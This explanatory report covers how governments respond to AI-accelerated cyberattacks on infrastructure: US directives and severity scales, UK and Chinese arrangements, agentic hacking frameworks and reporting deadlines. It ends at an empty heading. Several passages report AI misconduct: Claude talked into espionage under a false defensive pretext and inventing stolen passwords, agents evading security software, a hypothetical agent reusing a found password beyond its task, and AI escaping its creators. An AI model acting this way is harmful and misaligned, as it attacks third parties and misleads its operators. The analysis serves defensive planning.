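# Government playbooks for AI-accelerated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

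## What is a government crisis playbook for cyberattacks?

A government crisis playbook for cyberattacks is a written plan for one kind of emergency, such as a blackout caused by hackers. It lists the conditions that start the response (triggers), the officials who decide, the steps they may take and the people they must call. Governments write these plans beforehand because several agencies each hold part of the authority to act and, at least in the United States, private companies own most of the systems at risk. Working out who does what during an attack takes time, and responders now have less of it. The FBI, the US federal police and domestic intelligence agency, wrote in its September 2026 cyber strategy that AI tools are "compressing intrusion timelines" and letting less skilled attackers in.

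### Incidents and the stages of response

US planners use the definition of a cyber incident in the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41. It covers any event on or through a computer network that harms, or is about to harm, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, the data on them or the infrastructure they control. In plain terms, someone reads what they should not, data changes without permission, or a system stops working. A *significant* cyber incident is one likely to do demonstrable harm to the country's security, foreign relations or economy, or to public confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. Several related incidents can qualify together even if none would alone.

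The best-known kind of attack uses ransomware, malicious software that scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them.

Critical infrastructure means the systems and services whose failure would endanger life, security or the economy. The US government divides it into sixteen sectors and assigns each to one or two federal agencies. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) lists the Treasury for finance, the Department of Energy for energy, the Environmental Protection Agency for water, and the Department of Homeland Security for communications, critical manufacturing and several other sectors.

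Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. While an office network failure cuts people off from data, a failure in operational technology may stop a treatment plant or cause a machine to damage itself. A responder who wipes and restarts the computer can make things worse. The FBI is putting a specialist in these systems in every field office, reasoning that standard incident response methods do not always work on them.

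Responders usually divide their work into stages. *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2023), a guide that the Federal Emergency Management Agency wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which coordinates US civilian cyber defence), uses a widely respected version from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. After preparation comes detection, when responders establish that an incident has happened, what type it is and how bad it is. They then contain it (stop it spreading), remove the intruder and whatever let the intruder in, restore normal service, and carry out a review.

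CISA went through these stages itself in May 2026, according to its own account, reprinted in HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*. A contractor had copied agency code and administrator credentials into a personal, public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Security Management's *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from Own Data Breach* says that an outside security company's automated scanner found the material on 13 May. The researcher who reported the leak emailed the contractor and tried a CISA form meant for software flaws, then turned to a journalist, whose question on 15 May finally started the response.

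CISA staff contained the leak by saving a copy of the repository, getting the original taken offline, disconnecting the agency's development environment and cutting off the contractor's access. The logs showed that nobody outside had used the credentials, so staff had no intruder to remove. The equivalent step was to replace every credential in every environment that the contractor had administered, which made the leaked ones useless. This took longer than staff expected because CISA's systems connect to those of so many partners. They then brought the development environment back.

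The agency also admitted that it had never written a playbook for GitHub and cloud systems, and that its staff spent part of the early response building one. That incident was mild, with no outage and no attacker. At another federal agency, hackers broke in through a software flaw that the agency had left unpatched for weeks, and CISA found that its response plans were outdated and untested. Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* reports that the lack of clear procedures delayed outside help.

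Real incidents are messier than the stages suggest. Teams often go back from containment to detection when they find another infected machine. CISA and its co-author warn that emergency managers can be well into dealing with the effects of an event before they learn that it is a cyber incident. Disruptions can also look like a coordinated attack when there is no evidence of one. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, described a series of disruptions in November 2026 that included a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights, disruption at banks and a data incident involving JPMorgan Chase customers. US officials said they had no evidence that the wider series was coordinated or malicious. A playbook that starts only after somebody confirms an attack would not have been activated, even if the payments and flights needed the same emergency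 measures.

### Plans, playbooks and checklists

A government crisis playbook covers one kind of emergency in enough detail to act on. It is narrower than a national plan, which assigns roles for incidents in general, and broader than a technical checklist, which lists the steps engineers should take on particular machines.

Suppose ransomware hits several electricity distributors in one region. Under the national plan, the FBI investigates, CISA helps the victims and the Department of Energy contributes its knowledge of the sector. A playbook would specify how many distributors must be affected before a named official calls the others, and whether a distributor may disconnect its control room from outside networks without asking permission. The checklist would give the order in which to disable accounts, cut connections and restart servers.

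People use the word "playbook" loosely. The document that CISA lacked in May 2026 was probably closer to a checklist, and the AI playbook it issued in January 2025 is mainly a guide to voluntary information sharing. The distinction between a plan and a playbook still matters, because a country can have a good national plan with no playbooks under it. In its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), CISA wrote that the plan is "not a step-by-step instruction manual" because every incident is different. The agency left more specific material, such as sector annexes and contingency plans, to later documents.

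Newer guidance from CISA is a partial step toward a shared playbook. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reported in November that it covers what the agency's staff should know about senior officials' information needs on major risks, national preparedness and CISA's ability to respond. It borrows terms from military and intelligence planning. Because the guidance is internal to one agency, a bank or a water company cannot plan around it as it could around a shared playbook.

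### How the United States organises its response

Directive 41, which President Obama signed in July 2016, is still the foundation of the federal response to cyberattacks. It divides the response into "lines of effort" that run at the same time, each with a lead agency. In September 2026, the FBI cited the directive as the basis for its leading role.

- **Threat response** belongs to the Department of Justice, acting through the FBI. It means investigating, collecting evidence, establishing who did it (attribution), finding other victims and disrupting the attacker.
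- **Asset response** belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, in practice CISA. It means technical help for the victim, a search for others with the same weakness, and a judgement about whether the damage could cascade through a sector or region.
- **Intelligence support** belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which assembles what the government knows about the threat and looks for gaps.
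- **Affected entity response** is the victim's own work of staying open, meeting its legal duties and talking to customers and the press. A federal agency that suffers an attack leads this itself. When the victim is a private company, the government typically stays out.

Because most infrastructure is privately owned, the last of these means that the company decides whether to shut down a pipeline or reopen a plant, unless another law requires otherwise. Federal responders also generally leave it to the victim to notify other companies and the public. The parties' interests can conflict, since investigators want evidence preserved and operators want their machines running. The White House asked federal agencies to balance the two but gave no formula for doing so.

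Two bodies coordinate the lines of effort. One of them, the Cyber Response Group, handles policy. A White House official chairs it, and its members are senior officials from the departments of State, Defense, Justice, the Treasury, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security and from the intelligence agencies. It settles disputes raised from lower levels and takes the largest questions to National Security Council committees.

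The Cyber Unified Coordination Group works at the operational level, and agencies form a new one for each significant incident. The National Security Council's senior committees or the Cyber Response Group can order its formation, or two or more of the agencies that normally sit on the Cyber Response Group can request it. Agencies must form one when a significant incident affects companies on the Secretary of Homeland Security's list of owners and operators for whom a cyber incident could reasonably have catastrophic regional or national effects. The group normally includes the lead agencies for threat, asset and intelligence work, along with the agency for any sector that the incident affects or is likely to affect. State governments, foreign partners and companies may take part when needed. After the intrusion through SolarWinds software came to light in December 2020, the FBI, CISA and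 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed such a group within days.

The Coordination Group has no powers of its own. Agencies use it to agree on priorities, but none can order the others to act. The White House wrote that the group should unify agencies' efforts without altering any agency's authority or chain of command, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. The group dissolves once the incident no longer needs more than one agency, and a report on its performance is due within 30 days.

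Obama also ordered preparations that closely resemble what goes into a playbook. Each participating agency had 90 days to write "enhanced coordination procedures" for an incident too big for its normal staff. The procedures had to provide for dedicated leadership, people, rooms and communications, and name the agency's contacts elsewhere in government. Each agency also had to identify a trained senior executive to oversee its part in a Coordination Group, and the sector agencies needed one for every sector they are responsible for.

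### The national plan and its unfinished update

The annex gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to submit a national cyber incident response plan. Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan* reports that the department had presented a first draft in 2009 but still had no final version when Obama signed the directive. The finished plan is dated 2016.

The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for an update to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP), and CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) promised one by the end of 2024. In December 2024, CISA released a draft for public comment. The draft keeps the structure of Directive 41 and specifies who makes each decision. For instance, the agencies of the Cyber Response Group set the severity of an incident by consensus, and the National Security Council steps in if they disagree. CISA decides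 whether to gather companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its standing partnership with industry. The Coordination Group sets shared priorities for the response. The draft lists the reasons for each of these decisions and the information needed to make it, but sets no deadlines.

The draft states that it is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government and covers only the cyber part of an emergency. If an attack on the grid cuts off a city's power, a separate structure under older emergency directives helps people without heat or water. Directive 41 provides for combining that structure with the group handling the cyber response.

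CISA seems never to have finalized the update. The comment period closed on 14 February 2025. CISA's web page for the plan, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still offered only the draft that August, and Matthews was still calling it a draft in late November 2026. This inference rests on the absence of any sign of a final plan, and an official announcement could settle it either way. But it would be odd for CISA to quietly publish a final plan that companies and states are supposed to build into their own planning. The 2016 plan therefore appears to remain in force, with the draft as the best guide to how agencies now expect to work. Cuts at CISA may explain some of the delay. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described the agency in October as still recovering from major staff losses.

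### The severity scale

Federal agencies rate incidents on a common scale from 0 to 5, and each level has a colour. The wording in the table below condenses Matthews's summary, and the last column follows CISA's draft.

| Level | Colour | Meaning | Effect under the draft plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Outside the plan |
| 1 | Green | Wider consequences unlikely | Outside the plan |
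| 2 | Yellow | Wider consequences possible | Some coordinating bodies may become involved |
| 3 | Orange | Measurable harm expected to security, safety or the economy | Counts as a significant cyber incident; agencies may form a Coordination Group |
| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant harm expected | As level 3 |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, stable government or American lives | As level 3 |

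The examples below illustrate the upper levels but are not official ratings. Ransomware that stops a large fuel pipeline for several days, as happened to Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, would fit level 3. Destructive software that disabled hospitals and ports in several states at once might reach level 4. Matthews's example of level 5 is the failure of a major power grid, which a presidential advisory council warned in 2018 could then disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and healthcare.

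The scale is a tool for discussion. CISA calls it qualitative, and the line between "measurable" and "significant" harm is a matter of judgement. The scale also measures expected harm, which creates a problem when an attack hits many targets quickly. If a hundred small utilities each report a minor intrusion on the same morning, the reports could look like a hundred separate level 1 incidents. The draft tells officials to consider scope and scale as well as the activity they observe. Directive 41 also allows them to treat related incidents as one, but someone must first notice that the incidents are related.

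### Britain and China

In Britain, a crisis committee called COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets, makes the top-level decisions in an emergency. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs it, and its membership changes with the emergency. COBR met in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware disrupted National Health Service hospitals. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, handles the technical response, while the National Crime Agency pursues serious criminals. Since 2018, Britain has ranked cyber incidents from Category 6, a localised incident, up to Category 1, a national cyber emergency, which is the reverse of the American numbering. At Category 1, ministers lead the strategic response through COBR and the Centre coordinates the work across government. Britain puts technical help and much of the intelligence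 about attackers in one organisation, whereas the United States divides them between CISA, the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

China starts from its general Emergency Response Law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: officials prevent and prepare, watch for early signs, respond and rescue people, and then rebuild. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the things to monitor and prevent. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide that applies the same four phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with AI models, and it recommends automated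 monitoring of models' inputs and outputs. The guide is written for companies that provide AI services, so it offers a power company under attack little help with maintaining the electricity supply. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's AI rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and do less about catastrophes.

### What "AI-accelerated" means

In an AI-accelerated cyber incident, AI does enough of the attacker's work to make the attack faster or increase the number of targets. Using a chatbot to correct the spelling in one fraudulent email doesn't accelerate much. Governments face a different problem when a criminal's software searches thousands of networks for a flaw, writes the code to exploit it and starts breaking in without supervision, even if each break-in uses a familiar method. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in June 2026 were concerned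 with this kind of attacker when they warned that AI has lowered the barriers to sophisticated attacks, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's summary, *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). In December, two House Oversight subcommittees held a hearing on AI-accelerated attacks, where Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, urged Congress to strengthen the institutions that respond to them.

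The definition is hard to apply in practice because victims may not learn for weeks, if ever, which tools the attacker used. AI involvement would therefore be a poor trigger for a playbook. The attack's speed and number of victims would be better triggers because responders can observe both.

In an attack *on* an AI system, by contrast, the intruder tampers with a model, corrupts the data it learns from or plants a backdoor, a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour when it receives a particular signal. The intruder may be a person working slowly and by hand. Recovery is unusual because restoring a server from last week's backup doesn't help if the model was already corrupt then, and the victim may need a clean model from its supplier.

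An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can also cause an incident that nobody ordered. For example, a company might tell an agent to find out why a delivery is late, and the agent might use a password it came across to enter the supplier's network. The most extreme case is what researchers call loss of control, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an AI system evading its creators and gathering resources to copy itself and gain power.

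Directive 41 would cover the agent in the supplier's network, because its definition of a cyber incident does not require intent. Its lines of effort fit the case less well. CISA could help the supplier as it would help any victim, but the FBI's strategy centers on imposing consequences on adversaries through arrests, seizures and sanctions, none of which will stop a program that is still running. The urgent step would be to contact whoever operates the agent and can switch it off.

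## How much do AI tools speed up and multiply attacks?

AI tools let attackers target many more organisations at once, and they let people with little skill attempt attacks that used to take an experienced hacker. The evidence that they make each break-in faster is weaker. In 2025, before the best-known current tools came out, attackers already took only about half an hour, on average, to get from a first foothold to wider access. The published timings for attacks that used AI cover only a few cases.

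Claims about "faster" attacks often mix up four measurements. An attack can begin sooner after someone announces a software flaw, reach powerful accounts sooner after it begins, need less human work, or run against more targets at once. A gain on one doesn't guarantee a gain on the others.

### The tools behind the warnings

Most official warnings of late 2026 concern agentic offensive frameworks, software in which a person describes a goal in ordinary words and AI agents carry out many steps of the intrusion by turning that goal into commands and running them. The best known is ARTEX, which a Chinese cybersecurity engineer released for free in August 2026. It is officially a tool for penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine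 speed'* that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and eventually removed the original. Others already had copies, and a paid edition is in circulation. ARTEX can run on any large language model, so an AI company could not disable it by blocking its use of that company's model.

On 13 November, the FBI issued a notice about ARTEX, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Investigators had seen various attackers use ARTEX since August against banks, governments, energy companies, chip makers, telecommunications firms and others. CISA followed with an alert dated 30 November, the same week the FBI began Countershift, a campaign of advice on preparing for such attacks. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA wrote that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical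 infrastructure organisations, but gave no total. Greig's *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were among the victims.

Other governments have reported the same kind of attack. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that in late November Switzerland confirmed its first intrusions involving an AI agent, with victims in at least two sectors, including operators of critical infrastructure. These statements leave little doubt that attackers are using the frameworks widely, but nobody can calculate from them what share of all attacks involve AI, because no agency has published both the number of attacks involving AI and the total number of attacks.

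### From a flaw's disclosure to its first use

When a software maker announces a flaw, usually along with a patch to fix it, attackers race to exploit the flaw before customers install the patch. They were getting faster at this before AI could have helped much. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, calculated that attackers took an average of 32 days to exploit a flaw in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023.

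A ransomware case from August 2026 shows how little time defenders can have to patch a flaw. The attackers exploited a flaw in N-central, a program IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers remotely. The Record reported that the flaw gave outsiders full control of the N-central server without a password, and through it access to every machine the server managed. Companies commonly give themselves 7 to 30 days to patch a critical flaw, but ComplianceHub.Wiki, a trade website, noted that the attackers used this one before that period had begun. The case involves one flaw in one product, and it doesn't show whether AI made the attack faster.

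There is no interval with a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a patch for it. Google's security researchers reported in May 2026 that they had for the first time caught a criminal using a zero-day exploit that they believe AI helped to develop (summarized by Larsen, a member of the team, in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*). Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had apparently used Cairn, a framework similar to ARTEX, to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia. Both companies sell security services and are inferring how the attackers worked.

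### From entry to high-level access

An attacker who gets into one employee's laptop can do limited harm, so attackers look for privileged access, meaning control of an account that can change other accounts and machines. The most widely quoted AI figure is that some intrusions with ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours.

Microsoft described the cases in October. Its *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) concerns a group the company calls Storm-0940, which attacked customers of ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software. The FBI repeated the figure in its November notice. Canadian officials also said they had handled incidents in which attackers went from selecting a target to gaining privileged access in the target's cloud systems in less than three hours.

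"Some intrusions" presumably refers to the quickest ones. None of the three gave an average or said how many cases the figure was based on. Microsoft has a financial reason to exaggerate these attacks because it sells protection against them, but two governments agree with it, so the company probably didn't invent the problem.

CrowdStrike, another security vendor, publishes the average "breakout time", which is how long an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to a second machine or a more powerful account. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. People carried out most of these attacks.

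The three-hour figure is measured from when the attacker picks a target, so it includes studying the victim and getting in, which breakout time leaves out. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that AI makes attackers six times slower, and the three-hour figure alone doesn't show that AI speeds them up. Settling the question would require timing AI-run and human-run attacks over the same stages. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, a sceptical essay from 2026, reports a search for such a comparison that found only marketing articles without a stated method.

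AI may save more time before the attack begins. According to CyberInsider, Google found that one criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large operation for stealing login details in under six hours. This is again a vendor's figure for a single case, but it includes the time spent putting the operation together, which breakout time leaves out.

### The share of the work done without a person

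The best-known figure is that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of an espionage operation on its own, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of an announcement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted the campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive tests for a security firm. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

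Anthropic said that only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the human operators had to check its results. They also made the main decisions themselves, such as when to move from studying a target to breaking in. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of Claude's share of the work in one campaign that used its own product, and the remaining 10 to 20% may well have been the hardest part.

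More recent cases suggest less human supervision, although the reports give no percentage. Italy's cybersecurity agency described attacks in which one AI agent assigned tasks and reviewed the results while five others did the work, from gathering information to staying inside the network. The agents worked in parallel without human help and compromised large numbers of systems within hours. In some cases, they wrote new malicious code during the attack to get past security software.

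A laboratory test gives a cleaner measurement because the testers know exactly what help the model had. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The institute built a simulated company network in which a complete takeover required 32 steps. According to MalwareTech, the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Its success rate was still rising when it reached the testers' spending limit.

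The institute made this network vulnerable on purpose and gave it no security software or defenders. The test therefore measured whether a model can link many steps together by itself, and the model's success rate does not estimate the chance of breaking into a real bank. Anthropic has since released more capable models, which would probably do better on the same network.

### The number of targets attacked at once

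The largest figure in the official warnings comes from the ConnectWise case. After compromising the supplier, the attackers tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 downstream organisations, compared with about 30 targets in the 2025 espionage campaign. The FBI did not say how many of the attempts worked.

AI explains only part of that contrast. An attacker who gets into a supplier can reach its customers with or without AI. In 2021, before attackers had useful AI agents, the criminal group REvil compromised about 60 direct customers of Kaseya, another maker of IT management software, and then hit around 1,500 businesses further down the chain. That number is of the same order, and it counts actual victims. AI probably contributes at the next stage, when attackers search the networks they can reach. Access to two thousand networks is of limited use to a small team that has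 to search each one by hand, while a set of AI agents can search many at once.

Some of the other figures measure different things. Criminals who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions stole the personal data of about 67,000 people, but that figure doesn't show how many institutions were attacked. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI thinks the true number of installations is much higher, since many will be behind firewalls. The number of installations doesn't show how many attacks took place, however, and some installations may belong to legitimate testers.

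The FBI also warned that ARTEX allows people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets. Criminals don't seem to find it quite that easy yet. Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, told Otto that users of Russian-language forums are asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. Gray is watching for services that would run the tools for paying customers, as happened with ransomware. If that market develops, the number of attackers could grow much further even if the AI doesn't improve.

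### Why repair lags behind discovery

AI models can search software for flaws continuously, and whoever runs them can start as many copies as the budget allows. Fixing a flaw involves people who have to wait for one another. The software's maker must confirm the flaw, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. Each customer must then hear about the patch, test it and find a time to install it. A power station or chip plant may have to wait for its next planned shutdown. In the meantime, an attacker needs to find only one customer that has not installed the patch.

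AI can help software makers with their part. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. The customers' part is harder to speed up, because much of the delay comes from having to keep services running. Finding more flaws also lengthens the queue of patches, at least for a while, because the same maintenance staff have to handle them all.

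In September 2026 Colleen Ferranti, an FBI official, said that organisations can no longer patch once a quarter and should patch continuously, starting with the riskiest flaws (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). This is sound advice for an office network, but it is hard to follow for an operator who needs an engineer on site and a spare pump before restarting a control computer. It also would not have protected the N-central users, because a customer cannot install a patch before the maker releases it.

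In its alert, CISA advises organisations that cannot patch promptly to consider removing the vulnerable system or adding other protection around it. Canada's government announced on 30 November that it might take some public web pages and services offline while it installed patches. The public can therefore lose a service because of a flaw that nobody has yet used against it. Losing a government website is an inconvenience, but shutting down a vulnerable system that handles payments or water supply could cause the disruption that the operator is trying to prevent.

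### What remains slow

Getting into a company's computers is a different task from controlling its machinery. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the ARTEX framework to speed up their existing work of scouting networks, attacking login details and exploiting web applications. These tasks don't require the attacker to know how a turbine or a treatment plant works.

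An attacker who wants to cause a particular kind of physical damage has to learn what equipment a site has, how its engineers set it up and which safety systems would activate. These details vary from site to site, and only the staff know some of them. The hackers who cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 had been in the distributors' networks for at least six months. AI can probably shorten such preparation by reading stolen manuals and drawings quickly. It can't easily check its conclusions, though, because an experiment on a running plant may trip an alarm or shut the plant down too early.

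An attacker can stop a plant without understanding how it works. In the Colonial Pipeline case, the ransomware hit business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Such attacks need only the skills that the frameworks already automate. In the near term, planners are therefore more likely to face many crude stoppages than carefully engineered destruction, which will probably remain the work of a few patient, well-resourced groups.

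### Is "machine speed" exaggerated?

MalwareTech is the pen name of Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry. *Machine Speed is a lie* predates the wave of attacks in October and November 2026, and some of its arguments have held up better than others.

Attacks that spread without human help are decades old, and some were far faster than anything a language model can do, because a model produces its output a word or so at a time. In 1988 the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes.

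This is correct, but a worm does the same thing on every machine and stops when it meets one without the flaw it was built to exploit. MalwareTech also notes that criminals have long automated the first break-in, while people have done most of the work of exploring a victim's network and gaining control of it. Those partly manual attacks, ransomware against companies and espionage by states, also tend to do the most damage. The Italian cases matter because AI agents did the work of exploring networks and gaining control, on many systems at once.

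MalwareTech also argues that AI can't be the main reason attackers have become faster. CrowdStrike's breakout times were already falling steadily before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. CrowdStrike has reported an 89% increase in attacks by groups that use AI, but it has not shown that AI caused the faster breakouts. The argument still holds, because the November warnings include no comparison that could show such an effect, and the under-three-hours cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show one.

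MalwareTech estimates that each of the UK institute's attempts with Mythos Preview would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500. With three successes in ten attempts, a complete takeover comes to between $8,000 and $42,000, and a criminal could hire several people for that money. But this calculation depends on the price of one expensive model in the spring of 2026, and ARTEX is free and works with other models, including cheap ones. People also need rest, and a gang that wanted to attack a hundred companies in one weekend would struggle to hire enough of them.

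The claim that most attackers are not adopting AI and that AI-automated attacks are "extremely rare" has held up worst. Six groups named by Microsoft, "numerous" incidents in the United States and reports from dozens of other countries do not fit well with "extremely rare". Most attackers may still not use AI. MalwareTech rightly observes that every attack involving AI makes headlines while ordinary fraud goes unreported, so news coverage is a poor guide to the share of attackers who use AI.

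CISA takes the more moderate view that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change attackers' tactics or the flaws they target. Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said much the same in September, and he expects the measures that would have stopped past attacks to stop those of the next 18 months too. The zero-day cases are an exception if Google and Amazon are right about them, because organisations cannot install a patch that the vendor has not yet released. Otherwise the evidence supports CISA, which is good news for any single organisation that has done the basic security work.

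A country has a limited number of people who can help victims of cyberattacks. Incident response firms told Reuters in late November that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. One of them, the Israeli company Sygnia, reached capacity on 29 October, when a client in Asia reported a breach, according to Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, noted that not every firm is struggling. The firms believe AI is behind the increase, but their belief is not proof. Whatever the cause, a victim may not get help in such a month, even if responders have handled the same kind of attack many times before. A playbook that relies on each company hiring its own experts therefore needs a rule for which victims get help first.

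## Where do existing institutions lose time?

Governments usually lose the most time before a victim discovers the breach, which is when their own deadlines start. More hours are then spent deciding whom to tell, whether other victims belong to the same attack, and which agency may act. Some of this delay is useful because it keeps officials from shutting down a healthy power station or accusing the wrong country.

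### One attack from discovery to action

In an invented case, an American company remotely maintains control-room computers for 400 small electricity and water utilities, most of them in the United States and a few in Belgium. Attackers break into the company's systems, and early on a Monday they use its access to enter five of the utilities. Their AI agents then start attacking the rest.

Against a quiet intruder, earlier detection could save far more time than a stricter reporting rule. An engineer at a utility might be unable to sign in at 8 a.m., assume that an update has gone wrong, and realise by 2 p.m. that it is an attack after finding an administrator account that no colleague recognises. That would be fast compared with the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2024, in which the median time from break-in to discovery was 11 days. The median was five days when the attackers announced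 themselves, usually with a ransom note, and 26 days when an outsider had to tell the victim.

Legal reporting deadlines start when an organisation discovers an incident. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A Belgian utility that discovered one at 2 p.m. on Monday would have until 2 p.m. on Tuesday to tell the authorities whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the effects could cross a border. By 2 p.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after discovery, it must send them a first assessment of the severity and impact. A final report is due a month after that. The authorities should answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible. If both sides took the full 24 hours, the utility would first get advice two days after discovery.

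The American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. These requirements don't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. It is unclear whether the agency met that date. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the White House's AI task force was still discussing in mid-November how to encourage infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. That suggests no general duty to report was in effect yet, although officials might want companies to disclose more than the law requires.

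Narrower American rules are stricter:

| Rule | Who reports | Time allowed | Clock starts when the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Organisations in important sectors | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Learns of a significant incident |
| US 2022 Act, once its rule takes effect | Infrastructure companies that the rule covers | 72 hours | Reasonably believes an incident happened |
| US banking regulators' rule | Banks | 36 hours | Determines that a serious incident happened |
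| North American grid standard | Operators of the high-voltage grid | 1 hour | Determines that an incident is reportable |

The utilities in the example are probably too small for the one-hour rule, which mostly leaves out local distribution.

If the American engineer phones the local FBI office on Monday afternoon anyway, the 2022 Act allows a federal agency up to 24 hours to pass an incident report to CISA. The other 395 utilities need technical traces specific enough to let them check their own machines, and the victim's lawyers may want a say in whether to share them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they monitor their networks for threats and share what they find. Without the law, Reuters explains, some defensive monitoring might break wiretapping or surveillance rules.

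Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it in mid-November. *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026) notes that by March 2026 companies had been through "multiple lapses and reauthorizations". The current extension runs out in December 2026. A lapse does not forbid sharing, but a company that used to send out a list of hostile addresses within minutes may show the list to its lawyers first. There seem to be no good figures for how long that takes.

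By Tuesday morning, several agencies each know part of what happened. They have to agree on a severity level, but US policy sets no deadline for that or for forming a Coordination Group. SolarWinds gives a rough idea of the usual delay. Agencies announced their group on 16 December 2020, three days after the intrusion became public. CISA had already ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the compromised software, so the wait did not delay the whole response.

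Institutions can also lose time obtaining legal authority. A utility can disconnect its own computers at any time, but it cannot lawfully break into the attackers' server because the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access without authorisation. The administration's March 2026 strategy promises companies incentives to disrupt attackers' networks, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the law remains in force regardless of any executive order. The FBI can instead ask a court for a warrant. In 2021 it obtained one to remove hackers' backdoors from hundreds of American email servers, more than five weeks after Microsoft had disclosed the flaws. Much of that time was probably spent letting owners remove the backdoors themselves, so the case is a poor measure of how quickly a judge can approve a warrant. Emergency orders to grid operators require a different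 authority, which is available only after the president declares a grid security emergency in writing.

A company can act very quickly when it can decide alone to shut down a system. Colonial Pipeline shut down its whole pipeline about an hour after an employee found the ransom note. The federal government relaxed the limits on fuel-truck drivers' hours two days later.

### What the delay costs

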